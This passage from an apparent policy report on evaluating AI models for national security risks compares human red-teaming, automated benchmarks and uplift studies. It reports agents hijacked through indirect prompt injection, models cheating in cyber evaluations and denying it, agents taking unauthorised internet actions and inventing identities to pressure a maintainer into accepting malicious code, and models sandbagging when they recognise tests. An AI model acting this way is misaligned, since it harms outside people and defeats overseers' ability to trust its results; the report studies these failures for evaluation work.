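Dubois and colleagues show why the choice of scanner matters with a set of 40 hacking exercises that AI agents attempted ten times each. The agents scored lower than expected. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped partway through, so the low scores partly reflected refusals.

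To find out how common this was, the researchers first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways and newer models word their refusals differently from older ones. Some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. The researchers concluded that they needed a more sophisticated scanner.

They would not have known this without reading transcripts themselves, and the guide treats manual reading as a separate step that evaluators should not skip. Since nobody can read everything, it suggests choosing transcripts deliberately. Successes that took suspiciously few steps may point to a shortcut, and failures on easy tasks may point to a broken tool. Evaluators should also read a disproportionate number of transcripts from any rare but important category. In a national security test, these would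 probably be the few conversations in which a model came close to giving real help.

Evaluators need to check a sample of a scanner's results by hand, as they would with an autograder. One person may be enough when the question has an objective answer, such as whether code runs. Whether an answer is harmful is more a matter of opinion, so AISI advises that several people may need to label it. Labelling nuclear or biological material would need specialists, so scanners reduce the amount of expert reading but don't eliminate it.

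Scout's published examples mostly come from agents working alone, but Dubois and colleagues also include conversations between chatbots and people. The organisers of a human-led exercise could use a scanner to find every refusal, then check whether the testers tried again or gave up, and use the results to improve the next briefing.

### Following one long run with Transect

Scout is most useful for finding the same thing across many transcripts. A single transcript can also be too long to follow, particularly when one AI agent delegates work to others. AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduces a tool, built on Scout, for following such transcripts. The British institute released the tool on 7 October 2026.

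Transect turns a long run into a timeline. Some of its scanners copy facts from the record, such as when a person sent a message or how much text the agent produced. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing at each point, according to categories the evaluators defined in advance. A reviewer can click from any label or event to the original passage.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) demonstrates the tool on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine learning paper. The agent launched helper agents 79 times, and together they generated about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The timeline showed that the agents first spent a long stretch on permissions and other practical problems, then ran experiments, and then repeatedly wrote and reviewed their own work. They used about 7.8 million tokens on self-review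 and 22,000 on coming up with solutions.

The scanner labelled only two of the lead agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. It gave each output just one main label, so it could have missed hypotheses that appeared in the middle of other work. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat the missing labels as weak evidence that the agent formed few hypotheses. A reader searching red-team transcripts for dangerous advice should be equally careful, since the advice may be a small part of an otherwise harmless answer.

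Claude Opus 4.7 also did the labelling, and judged each output five times. All five judgements agreed for 82% of the outputs. This measures the model's consistency, but a model can make the same mistake five times. It was also judging work by a copy of itself. Transect can use several models as judges instead, which would expose some errors, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

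Measuring how often the labels are right requires comparing them with labels that people have assigned independently, which Pilditch and colleagues did not have for this run. Transect stores the instructions, inputs and answers behind each judgement so a human expert can check them later. The expert would need enough time to read the passages the software did not flag as well as those it did.

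## What do people find that automated tests miss, and the reverse?

A human tester can follow up on an odd answer, and an expert can tell when the next reply has become dangerous. Automated tests can put far more questions to far more models, and can repeat them unchanged when a new model comes out. Few people in the field would dispute this, but the public evidence is uneven. Most of the quantitative evidence comes from computer security, where a program can immediately check whether an attack has worked. Much less is known about what expert judgement adds in weapons testing, because most of those transcripts are secret.

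| Quality | Which method seems better | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Human-led red-teaming | Weak. Experts in the ARES trial held longer conversations by hand, but nobody counted the dangers that only a long conversation revealed |
| Adapting to answers | Human-led, though automated red-teaming also adapts | Indirect. People broke every model in a large competition, but no fixed test ran beside it |
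| Expert judgement | Human-led | Moderate. Models' ratings of risky chemistry questions matched experts' ratings only weakly |
| Breadth | Automated | Good. Testers in the ARES trial covered far more conversations with software than without it |
| Cost | Automated, per question | Mostly asserted. Few studies publish their costs |
| Repeatability | Automated evaluation | Good for the questions, weaker for the scores, which depend on the test's settings |
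| Comparing models | Automated evaluation | Good, as long as the questions are still hard enough |

### What an automated evaluation measures

In October 2026, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. It is the first benchmark from an agreement Scale made in February 2025 with the centre now called CAISSI, and government specialists helped decide what it should include. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning a legitimate researcher and someone planning harm could both ask them.

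*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% accuracy on 600 questions, and the best reached about 67%. Those tests produced at least 18,000 answers, far more than a panel of chemists could collect by hand. Every model also gets the same questions, so differences between testers cannot explain a gap between two scores. Chance can still explain a small gap, because a score of 50% on 600 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

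The chemists applied their judgement to the questions and the marking before any model answered, so the test takes little work to repeat, but nobody follows up surprising answers. Two models could score 50% while knowing different halves of the subject, and only one of those halves might include the steps where someone trying to make a weapon would get stuck. The average score would not show this difference, but a chemist questioning the models would probably notice it quickly.

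DualChem also found that models often recognised that a question was dual-use and then answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This result is worrying across hundreds of questions, but it is hard to call any single answer a failure, because the questions are deliberately ambiguous and an honest chemist should get help. A human tester could add details about who is asking and why, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

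Scale keeps the questions private. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on the test than at the skill it is meant to measure. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform (AITE), which opened in July 2026, also keeps its test data private. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), an outside organisation gives NIST unpublished data and a task to perform on it, and developers submit their models. NIST runs every model on the hidden data and publishes a leaderboard of scores with their uncertainty.

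AITE illustrates what automated evaluation does best, which is to compare models on identical terms with a neutral party scoring them, though it does not test for dangerous capabilities. NIST (2026) announced three initial tasks, all in image analysis, from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The platform started with results from a single model. NIST wants it to grow to hundreds of fully automated tests and to hold sensitive but unclassified data.

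Hidden questions can still become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risks.

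An average score can hide this kind of progress. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks that every model solves and 20 hard ones. If one model solves 5 of the hard tasks and its successor solves 15, the overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, although success on the tasks that matter has tripled. Someone has to look at the individual tasks to see that, and an expert has to write harder ones.

### Manual and automated attacks on the same puzzles

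The largest direct comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode sets puzzles about AI models. In a typical puzzle, a language model guards a secret string of characters and the player tries to get it. Players can type into a chat window or write a program that sends messages for them. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles, made between February 2024 and March 2025. They treated each person's work on each puzzle as one case:

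| How the person worked | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (both rows above) | 347 | 69.5% |
| Manual work only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |

Automation had a higher success rate than manual play on 25 of the 30 puzzles. The choice of puzzles does not explain its lead. If the manual players had spread their efforts over the puzzles in the same proportions as the automated players, their success rate would still have been about 48%.

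Differences between the players are a more likely explanation. People who write a program to attack a language model are probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. Mulla and colleagues also labelled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so nearly everyone who tried a few messages on a puzzle and left counts as a failure of the manual method. Half the players sent no more than 18 messages in total, and 41% never solved anything.

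The study therefore cannot show that a given expert would do 22 percentage points better with a program. To measure that, Dreadnode would have to randomly assign each player to one method. People wrote the programs, and in more than half of the automated cases they also did some of the work by hand, so the result does not show that machines outperform people.

There is less evidence on what manual players did better. They were ahead on five puzzles, but at most about fifteen people used automation on any of these, and on one puzzle only two did. Mulla and colleagues suggest that manual work suits puzzles that need creative reasoning. This is plausible, but five puzzles with so few people using automation can't establish it.

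Mulla and colleagues also report that manual players were faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated players. They warn that this is partly a selection effect, since players have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes. The figures on speed and effort are also inconsistent. The medians differ by a factor of nearly eight, but the paper puts the manual advantage at 5.2. It gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, which would mean about 410,000 attempts across the 868 automated sessions, almost twice the total recorded for all sessions. The success rates are internally consistent and deserve more weight.

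### What 464 people found in a public competition

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to hijack AI agents through indirect prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions like those in CSET's email example. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every case, keep it from revealing the attack in its final message to the user. UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored the event, and CAISI helped design the analysis.

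Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
| Models | 13 |
| Scenarios | 41 |
| Attempts | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Lowest success rate | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Participants broke every model at least once. Even a success rate of 0.5% is not very reassuring, because a patient attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 140 attempts if each attempt were independent. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. The rate should have fallen if participants had been running out of attacks, so a longer competition would probably have found more successful attacks.

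More successful attacks do not necessarily mean more weaknesses, however, because participants could score with slight variations on one idea, even though the organisers removed exact duplicates. Some families of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. When the researchers later tried the successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but those that had worked on the weaker models seldom worked on the more robust ones. An agency with little expert time could therefore have its best people attack the best-defended model, then use software to test their attacks on the others.

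CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that fixed tests go out of date because real attackers keep inventing new attacks and tailoring them to particular defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks that adapted to the target got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. This is good evidence that fixed tests can miss weaknesses, but it doesn't show that only people can find them, since software can adapt too. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced an automated technique that finds ways past the best-defended systems. The red-teaming competition had no automated group for comparison.

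It includes one of the few public figures on cost. The prizes came to $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per successful attack. This excludes the cost of staff and running the models, and much of the participants' work was in effect unpaid. Manual testing can still be cheap when anyone may take part, but testing on a subject that requires a security clearance can't be open to everyone.

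The competition is a weaker tool for comparing models because participants could choose which ones to attack, and a few very skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputations wouldn't influence these choices, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. Still, if several of the most skilled participants had happened to concentrate on one model, it would have looked less secure than it was. This is unlikely to explain the large gap between 0.5% and 8.5%, but it could explain a gap between 2% and 3%.

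### How far do these results apply to weapons?

Crucible's puzzles and the hijacking competition have quick, fairly clear tests of success. Crucible players succeed when they obtain the secret string, and in most of the competition's scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. This suits automation very well, because software that gets immediate feedback can keep trying variations until one works.

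The answer to a question about a biological or nuclear weapon contains no secret string that a program could check for. A program can send thousands of such questions, but a specialist or an autograder has to judge which replies are accurate and would help someone build the weapon. If specialists grade every reply, the automated search can go only as fast as they read. If an autograder does it, its mistakes will misdirect the search, as they can in ARES.

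The resemblance is closer for safeguard tests, because getting a model to answer a request it should refuse is a similar task whether the request concerns a secret string or a pathogen. A program can also often recognise a refusal. The results therefore support using automation to look for ways past safeguards. They give little support for using it to judge whether a model knows something dangerous, and they don't show how much a weapons expert would gain from it.

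The competition's conditions also made attacks easier than they usually are in practice. Participants saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker would have to find out. But each attack had to work in a single turn, so participants could not respond to what the agent did next. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

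### Measuring what people achieve with a model

A benchmark score or a red-team transcript shows what a model produced, but not what anyone could do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming exercises usually end when harmful content appears. The reports rarely compare it with what the same person could have found using a search engine. An uplift study does make that comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the same tasks to three groups:

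1. People with ordinary tools, including web search.
2. The model on its own.
3. People with the model.

They divide the third group's performance by the first group's to get an uplift ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody in the first group can do the task, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and needs the closest scrutiny.

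The model-only group helps to explain any improvement. DualChem, for example, found that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% unaided and about 48% with an AI model's help, while the models alone averaged about 50%. If the participants used a typical model, they did about as well as they would have by copying its answers. That would be worrying in one respect, because copying takes little skill. It would also suggest that their training added little to the model's answers and did not help them spot its mistakes. This is a guess, because Sehwag's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the model they used.

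RAND published the best-known early study of this kind in January 2024. Small teams wrote plans for large-scale biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts judged how viable the plans were, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two conditions. The models dated from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

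It was also weaker evidence of safety than it may have sounded, because only about a dozen teams took part, and a study that small can easily miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If 10% of people could complete a task unaided and 20% could do it with a model, a study would need about 325 people in each group to meet that standard. To detect a rise from 5% to 25%, it would need about 76 in each group.

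Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as proof that a model is harmless. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be acceptable and then check whether their data rule out anything larger. A study with a dozen teams can rule out only very large effects.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers a newer biological uplift trial and an outside evaluation of Beam, a model from the company Reflection. These used a different baseline, a comparable open model, and found no gain over it. This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, since someone planning harm could already download the open one. But it does not show how much either model adds to a search engine. If every new model is compared with the one before it, each can appear to add almost nothing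 while the total uplift becomes large.

What a study finds also depends on what it measures. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends identifying the obstacle that a model removes for a particular attacker, then measuring the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. A study that counted only successes would miss the effect of a model that cut the work from a year to a month without changing the success rate.

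Uplift studies have two further drawbacks. Researchers can't ask people to make a real weapon, so they use safer substitute tasks, and success at these may not predict success at making a weapon. The studies can also take months, by which time the developer may have released another model. Red-teaming by an expert is much faster, and it can help researchers decide which tasks are worth the expense of a trial.

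### Who checks the autograder?

People have to find out how often an autograder is wrong. When Mulla and colleagues asked two AI models to decide which Crucible sessions were automated, one identified 580 and the other 881. Telling a program from a person by the timing and wording of their messages is surely easier than judging whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

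To handle the disagreement, the researchers counted a session as automated if either model flagged it. This rule misses fewer automated sessions but mislabels more manual ones. A national security tester would probably make the same choice, even though it gives experts more to read, because overlooking a dangerous answer is worse than sending them a harmless one.

In DualChem, Scale's researchers had models rate how severe a question's dual-use risk was. Even when the models were given examples labelled by experts, their ratings matched the experts' only weakly and varied a great deal from case to case. Sehwag concludes that models can recognise a sensitive topic without being able to work out what makes a particular question dangerous. An autograder with this weakness would flag a textbook answer that mentions a nerve agent, and might pass a bland answer that solves a real problem for an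 attacker.

Even a good autograder can produce arbitrary results if it uses a cutoff score to decide whether an attack succeeded. In the hijacking competition, an AI judge rated most attacks from 0 to 10 on whether the agent's final message met the criteria, and an attack had to score above 7 to count as a success. The organisers chose that threshold from experience in earlier competitions and did not adjust it to the new data. A different threshold would have changed every model's success rate. Most scenarios also had a program that checked what the agent had done, so only two depended entirely on the AI judge.

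In 2025 AISI published a statistical framework that estimates how reliable an autograder is while answering the question the evaluation was designed for. The framework still needs human judgements to compare with the autograder's. If experts read 300 randomly chosen answers that an autograder has passed as harmless and find nothing dangerous, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed answers are dangerous. If the autograder passed 10,000 answers, nearly 100 of them could still be dangerous. Even 300 expert readings may be more than the programme can afford.

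### When the model under test cheats

People also have to check how an AI agent got its result, because it can get the right one by cheating. UK AISI's cyber evaluations ask an agent to find a hidden string in a simulated computer network, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that one of them, GPT-5.4, had a 14.1% rate of attempted cheating.

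Staff at the institute read transcripts from all the capability evaluations it publishes, and the institute believes that no undetected cheating inflated those results. It used an AI monitor to review what the agents did and measure how common attempts to cheat were. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. The published rates are still minimums, because they leave out any cheating that both the monitor and the readers missed.

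Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Staff at the institute accidentally set one model an impossible task. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. A human tester would probably have complained about the task, and the organisers would have found their mistake, whereas they would have learned only that the model had failed from a score of zero.

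### The incident of July 2026

A more serious case occurred within days of that publication. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

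In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

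Several of the testers' decisions contributed to this behavior. They gave the agents the internet access a human attacker would have, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 9 runs out of 43 are therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave like this elsewhere.

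An expert questioning Mythos 5 in a chat window would almost certainly not have discovered this behaviour. It appeared when agents worked alone for long periods on a hard task with real tools. The evaluation's score, which recorded only whether the agent found the hidden string, would not have revealed it either. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff looked at what the agent had been doing and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs using both automated scanning and expert reading.

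By 1 October, the institute had tightened its security and resumed most of its evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

### How testing programmes combine the methods

The simplest way to combine automated tests with human experts is still UK AISI's early approach, which was to run broad automated tests first and then have experts investigate the interesting results. This works well when the tests touch on every important danger. If they leave one out, the experts won't be sent to look for it, so a programme that uses this approach should also let some experts start without seeing the scores.

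In Gray Swan's competition, by contrast, people invented the attacks, and the organisers then selected 2,679 successful ones to make an automated benchmark that can test later models the same way each time. Because any stored set of attacks goes out of date, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists five further rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August. Reflection tested Beam both in the human competition and with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and added benchmarks and the uplift trial for biological risk.

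DualChem combined a benchmark with an uplift trial. The trial gives the benchmark score some practical meaning by showing that a model with mediocre accuracy can still improve a trained person's results considerably.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise a line of attack and then use software to try variations. This is sensible, and government testers did something similar with Anthropic's classifiers, using an automated system to turn a weak attack into an effective one. But the data from Mulla and colleagues do not show that this approach works best. Players who mixed manual and automated methods solved fewer puzzles than those who used automation alone, perhaps because people tend to switch methods when they are stuck.

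Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how scores related to uplift in models already tested on people. Researchers would run another human trial as an occasional check, or when the estimate crossed a threshold set in advance. This would save months of work on each model. The method depends on having enough good trials, which the field does not yet have. The estimate would be least reliable for a model that helps people in a way no earlier model did.

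## How much does a red-team result prove about safety?

If testers get a dangerous answer from an AI model and can reproduce it, they have shown that the model can fail. Finding nothing shows only that these particular testers did not find a failure in the time they had. CSET warns that people often mistake a promise to red-team a model for a promise that the model will be safe.

The difference matters a great deal in national security, where the feared failures are rare but a single one could kill many people. Tests that find no failures can still provide useful evidence, and testers can estimate how useful it is.

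### What one failure proves

A confirmed failure settles whether a model can fail, but not how much the failure matters. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic fixed a reported jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) in Claude Fable 5 and made the model available worldwide again on 1 July. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any cyber capabilities unique to its stronger Mythos models. The company also pointed out that there is no standard way to rate how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed four criteria:

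- how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of offensive task that capability helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
- how available the technique is.

By these criteria, a jailbreak that reveals only what a search engine would find is minor even if it works every time. A developer has an interest in a scale that makes its failures look small, but government testers also need a way to rate severity. Otherwise, a report of twelve failures sounds worse than a report of one, even if the one is far more dangerous.

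### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a share *p* of conversations. If testers hold *n* conversations that are independent of each other and representative of real use, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 35 clean conversations the bound is about 8.2%, and for 280 it is about 1.1%, so a model that passes all 280 could still fail in about one conversation in 94. For drug trials and operations in which no patient has yet been harmed, medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at roughly 3/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no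 harm does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

The bound falls slowly, so rare failures are very hard to rule out:

| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | 0.03% |
| 280 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

A test of 280 conversations would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000, yet that failure would occur about 100 times in ten million conversations. Popular models reach that volume quickly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day.

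Clean results are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to fail in 1% of conversations or in 0.5%. After 520 conversations without a failure, the official should put the chance of the higher rate at only about 7%, because a model that fails that often would probably have failed by then. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

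Kaur also finds that when failures are common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct, but it applies only to the question of how often a model fails. In the example with 1% and 0.5%, the official would expect about five failures in 520 conversations at the higher rate, so seeing just one is a reason to believe the lower rate. If the question is whether the model can produce a particular dangerous answer at all, one reproduced failure outweighs any number of clean conversations, as Kaur acknowledges.

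Nobody knows how rare the most serious weapons-related failures are. Kaur calculates that if they occur less than about once in 70,000 conversations, even a test of 100,000 conversations that found no failures could not halve the odds that the model has the higher of two such failure rates rather than the lower. Experts could not hold that many conversations. At 15 minutes each, the 300,000 in the last row of the table would take one person nearly 40 working years.

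Software can run many more tests than people can when it can also mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes evaluations of up to a million attempts at simple maths problems. Among models that had seemed almost perfect, one failed on 0.025% of the variants of a problem and another on 0.061%. But a model with no failures in such a test could still fail about once in 190,000 attempts.

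Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures before they occur. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, which is often low but not zero. Then they fit a line to how the risk rises across the ten riskiest questions and extend it to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

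A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the forecast could be one in 1,000 when the true rate is one in 100. The method also underestimated the risk of the single worst question about a third of the time, which could give a developer false confidence. It assumes that later questions will resemble the test questions and that attackers will not adapt. Still, it gets information from answers that a simple tally of failures would count as passes.

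### Why the formula does not fit human testers

Human red-teamers break both of the formula's assumptions, because their conversations are neither independent nor a sample of real use. An expert learns from one refusal how to word the next question. Kaur therefore argues that a hundred messages, each based on the last, count as one trial rather than a hundred. To run a second trial, the organisers would have to start again with a different tester who knows nothing about the first attempt.

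Counted this way, red-team exercises are very small samples. If the red team fails in one campaign, the upper bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed is 95%, which is almost no information. If red teams fail in all of five campaigns, the bound is 45%.

Conversations can overlap even when testers don't adapt. Suppose ten testers hold 28 conversations each, and conversations by the same tester are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1). The 280 conversations then provide about as much information as 76 independent ones, using a standard correction for such clusters (280 ÷ 3.7). This raises the bound from 1.1% to roughly 4%.

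It is less clear whether unrepresentative sampling makes a red-team result overstate or understate safety. Red-teamers look for problems, so 280 conversations in which a skilled team finds nothing may be stronger evidence of safety than 280 conversations with ordinary users. But real attackers may try things the team never thought of. Kaur compared the prompts in two public sets of attacks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts. Without one, nobody outside the companies can check how closely a red team resembles the attackers it imitates.

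The best response to these problems is to measure how reliably the testers find weaknesses. Organisers can give a red team a model with a known weakness and see whether the team finds it, much as airport managers send dummy weapons through security to test the screeners. Kaur calls this a positive control. Suppose a team is shown to succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, one campaign in which the team fails should lower that to 10%. A fixed test for one-in-1,000 failures would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

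Suppose the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models. A clean result then lowers the chance that the model is unacceptable only to 40%, because the team succeeds against almost every model and its failure this time was probably bad luck. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't make a red team informative. Both sets of numbers are invented, and the success rate against acceptable models is especially hard to estimate. But developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, and according to Kaur almost none report how often their testers succeed against those models.

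### Gaps in coverage and results nobody can repeat

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept questioning models about the same risk because harmful answers about it were easy to get. The paper warns that risks that take more effort to uncover may remain completely untested.

An overall total can hide these gaps. Two teams could each report 280 conversations across seven topics with no failures. If the first team held 40 conversations on each topic, the formula gives an upper bound of about 7% for each. If the second team held 250 on one topic and five on each of the other six, the bound is 1.2% for the first topic and 45% for each of the rest.

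Organisers can respond by assigning testers to topics, recruiting more widely (as in the Gray Swan competition that NIST helped to analyse), and reporting results by topic. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name any significant risks that testers knowingly left out. This takes little effort, though an agency may not want to publish a list of untested subjects.

Results are also hard to repeat. A model can give different answers to the same question, and another expert would ask different questions. The simulations of red-team instructions showed that even the briefing can change how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues consider results uninterpretable if the organisers don't report the briefing.

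A single harmful answer is easier to check than a whole exercise, because testers can replay the end of the saved conversation many times. CSET also suggests measuring how much testers have to change a prompt to get past a new model version's safeguards. This would give two teams something more precise to compare than their impressions, although a small change in wording can take an expert days to find.

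When a red team finds nothing, the closest thing to repeating the test is to have a second team work separately. If the second team also finds nothing, the case for safety is stronger. If it finds a serious failure, the organisers learn both that the model has this flaw and that the first team missed it.

### How much effort is enough?

A model can look incapable because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about AISI's methods, warns that a software bug can cause this in tests of AI agents. A limit on computing can have the same effect. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI raised the number of tokens that agents could use on each task. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones,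 a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token limit also changed how capable the best models seemed overall. AISI measured the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget too, because newer models make better use of extra computing.

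A fixed token limit can seriously mislead an official who reads that a model failed a test. The hardest tasks matter most, but they also need the most tokens, so the limit cuts them off. Evaluators had some reason to use low limits. AISI explained in March 2026 that extra computing had rarely changed the results of earlier models, which got stuck quickly. A limit that was harmless when evaluators chose it can therefore become misleading as models improve.

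AISI's main remedy is to report results at several computing budgets. If a model is still improving when the test stops, its score is only a lower limit on what it can do. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets" and on ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. It expects more computing to help with some tasks more than others. Agents benefit most when they can check their own work, for example by running code, while on a set of healthcare questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

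Human-led exercises need a similar check on whether experts had enough time. A token limit may affect a chat-based test of biological knowledge less than it affects a cyber test, but giving a virologist only ten hours also limits what the test can find. Organisers could record when testers made each discovery and see whether the rate of discovery had fallen by the end. In the Gray Swan competition, it had not.

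### Models that recognise tests, and models that change

Extra effort helps less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might refuse requests it would normally answer, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly to hide what it can do. The agent that worked out it was running on AISI's systems shows that models can pick up clues that they are being tested, though a model that notices a test won't necessarily change its behaviour.

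Asking more questions may not make a red-team result stronger evidence of safety. Kaur argues that if a model decides early on that it is being tested and behaves well from then on, all its later answers depend on that one decision. A thousand clean answers may be little better as evidence than ten. A positive control does not help either if the reference model behaves honestly and the model under test does not.

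Researchers have started to test possible solutions. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten ways of detecting sandbagging, based on an "auditing game" in which one side hides something in a model and the other looks for it. Human testers may also have an advantage over automated tests, because an expert can make a conversation look like ordinary work, whereas a long list of similar questions looks like a test. The advantage is smaller in weapons testing, where the subject itself may reveal that the model is being tested. Monitoring real use after release would provide a further check.

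Even an honest result can go out of date. CSET describes red-teaming as a snapshot of a model, since a developer may later change the model or its safeguards. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous because, as AISI noted in 2024, outsiders may invent new software for running agents or find new ways around safeguards.

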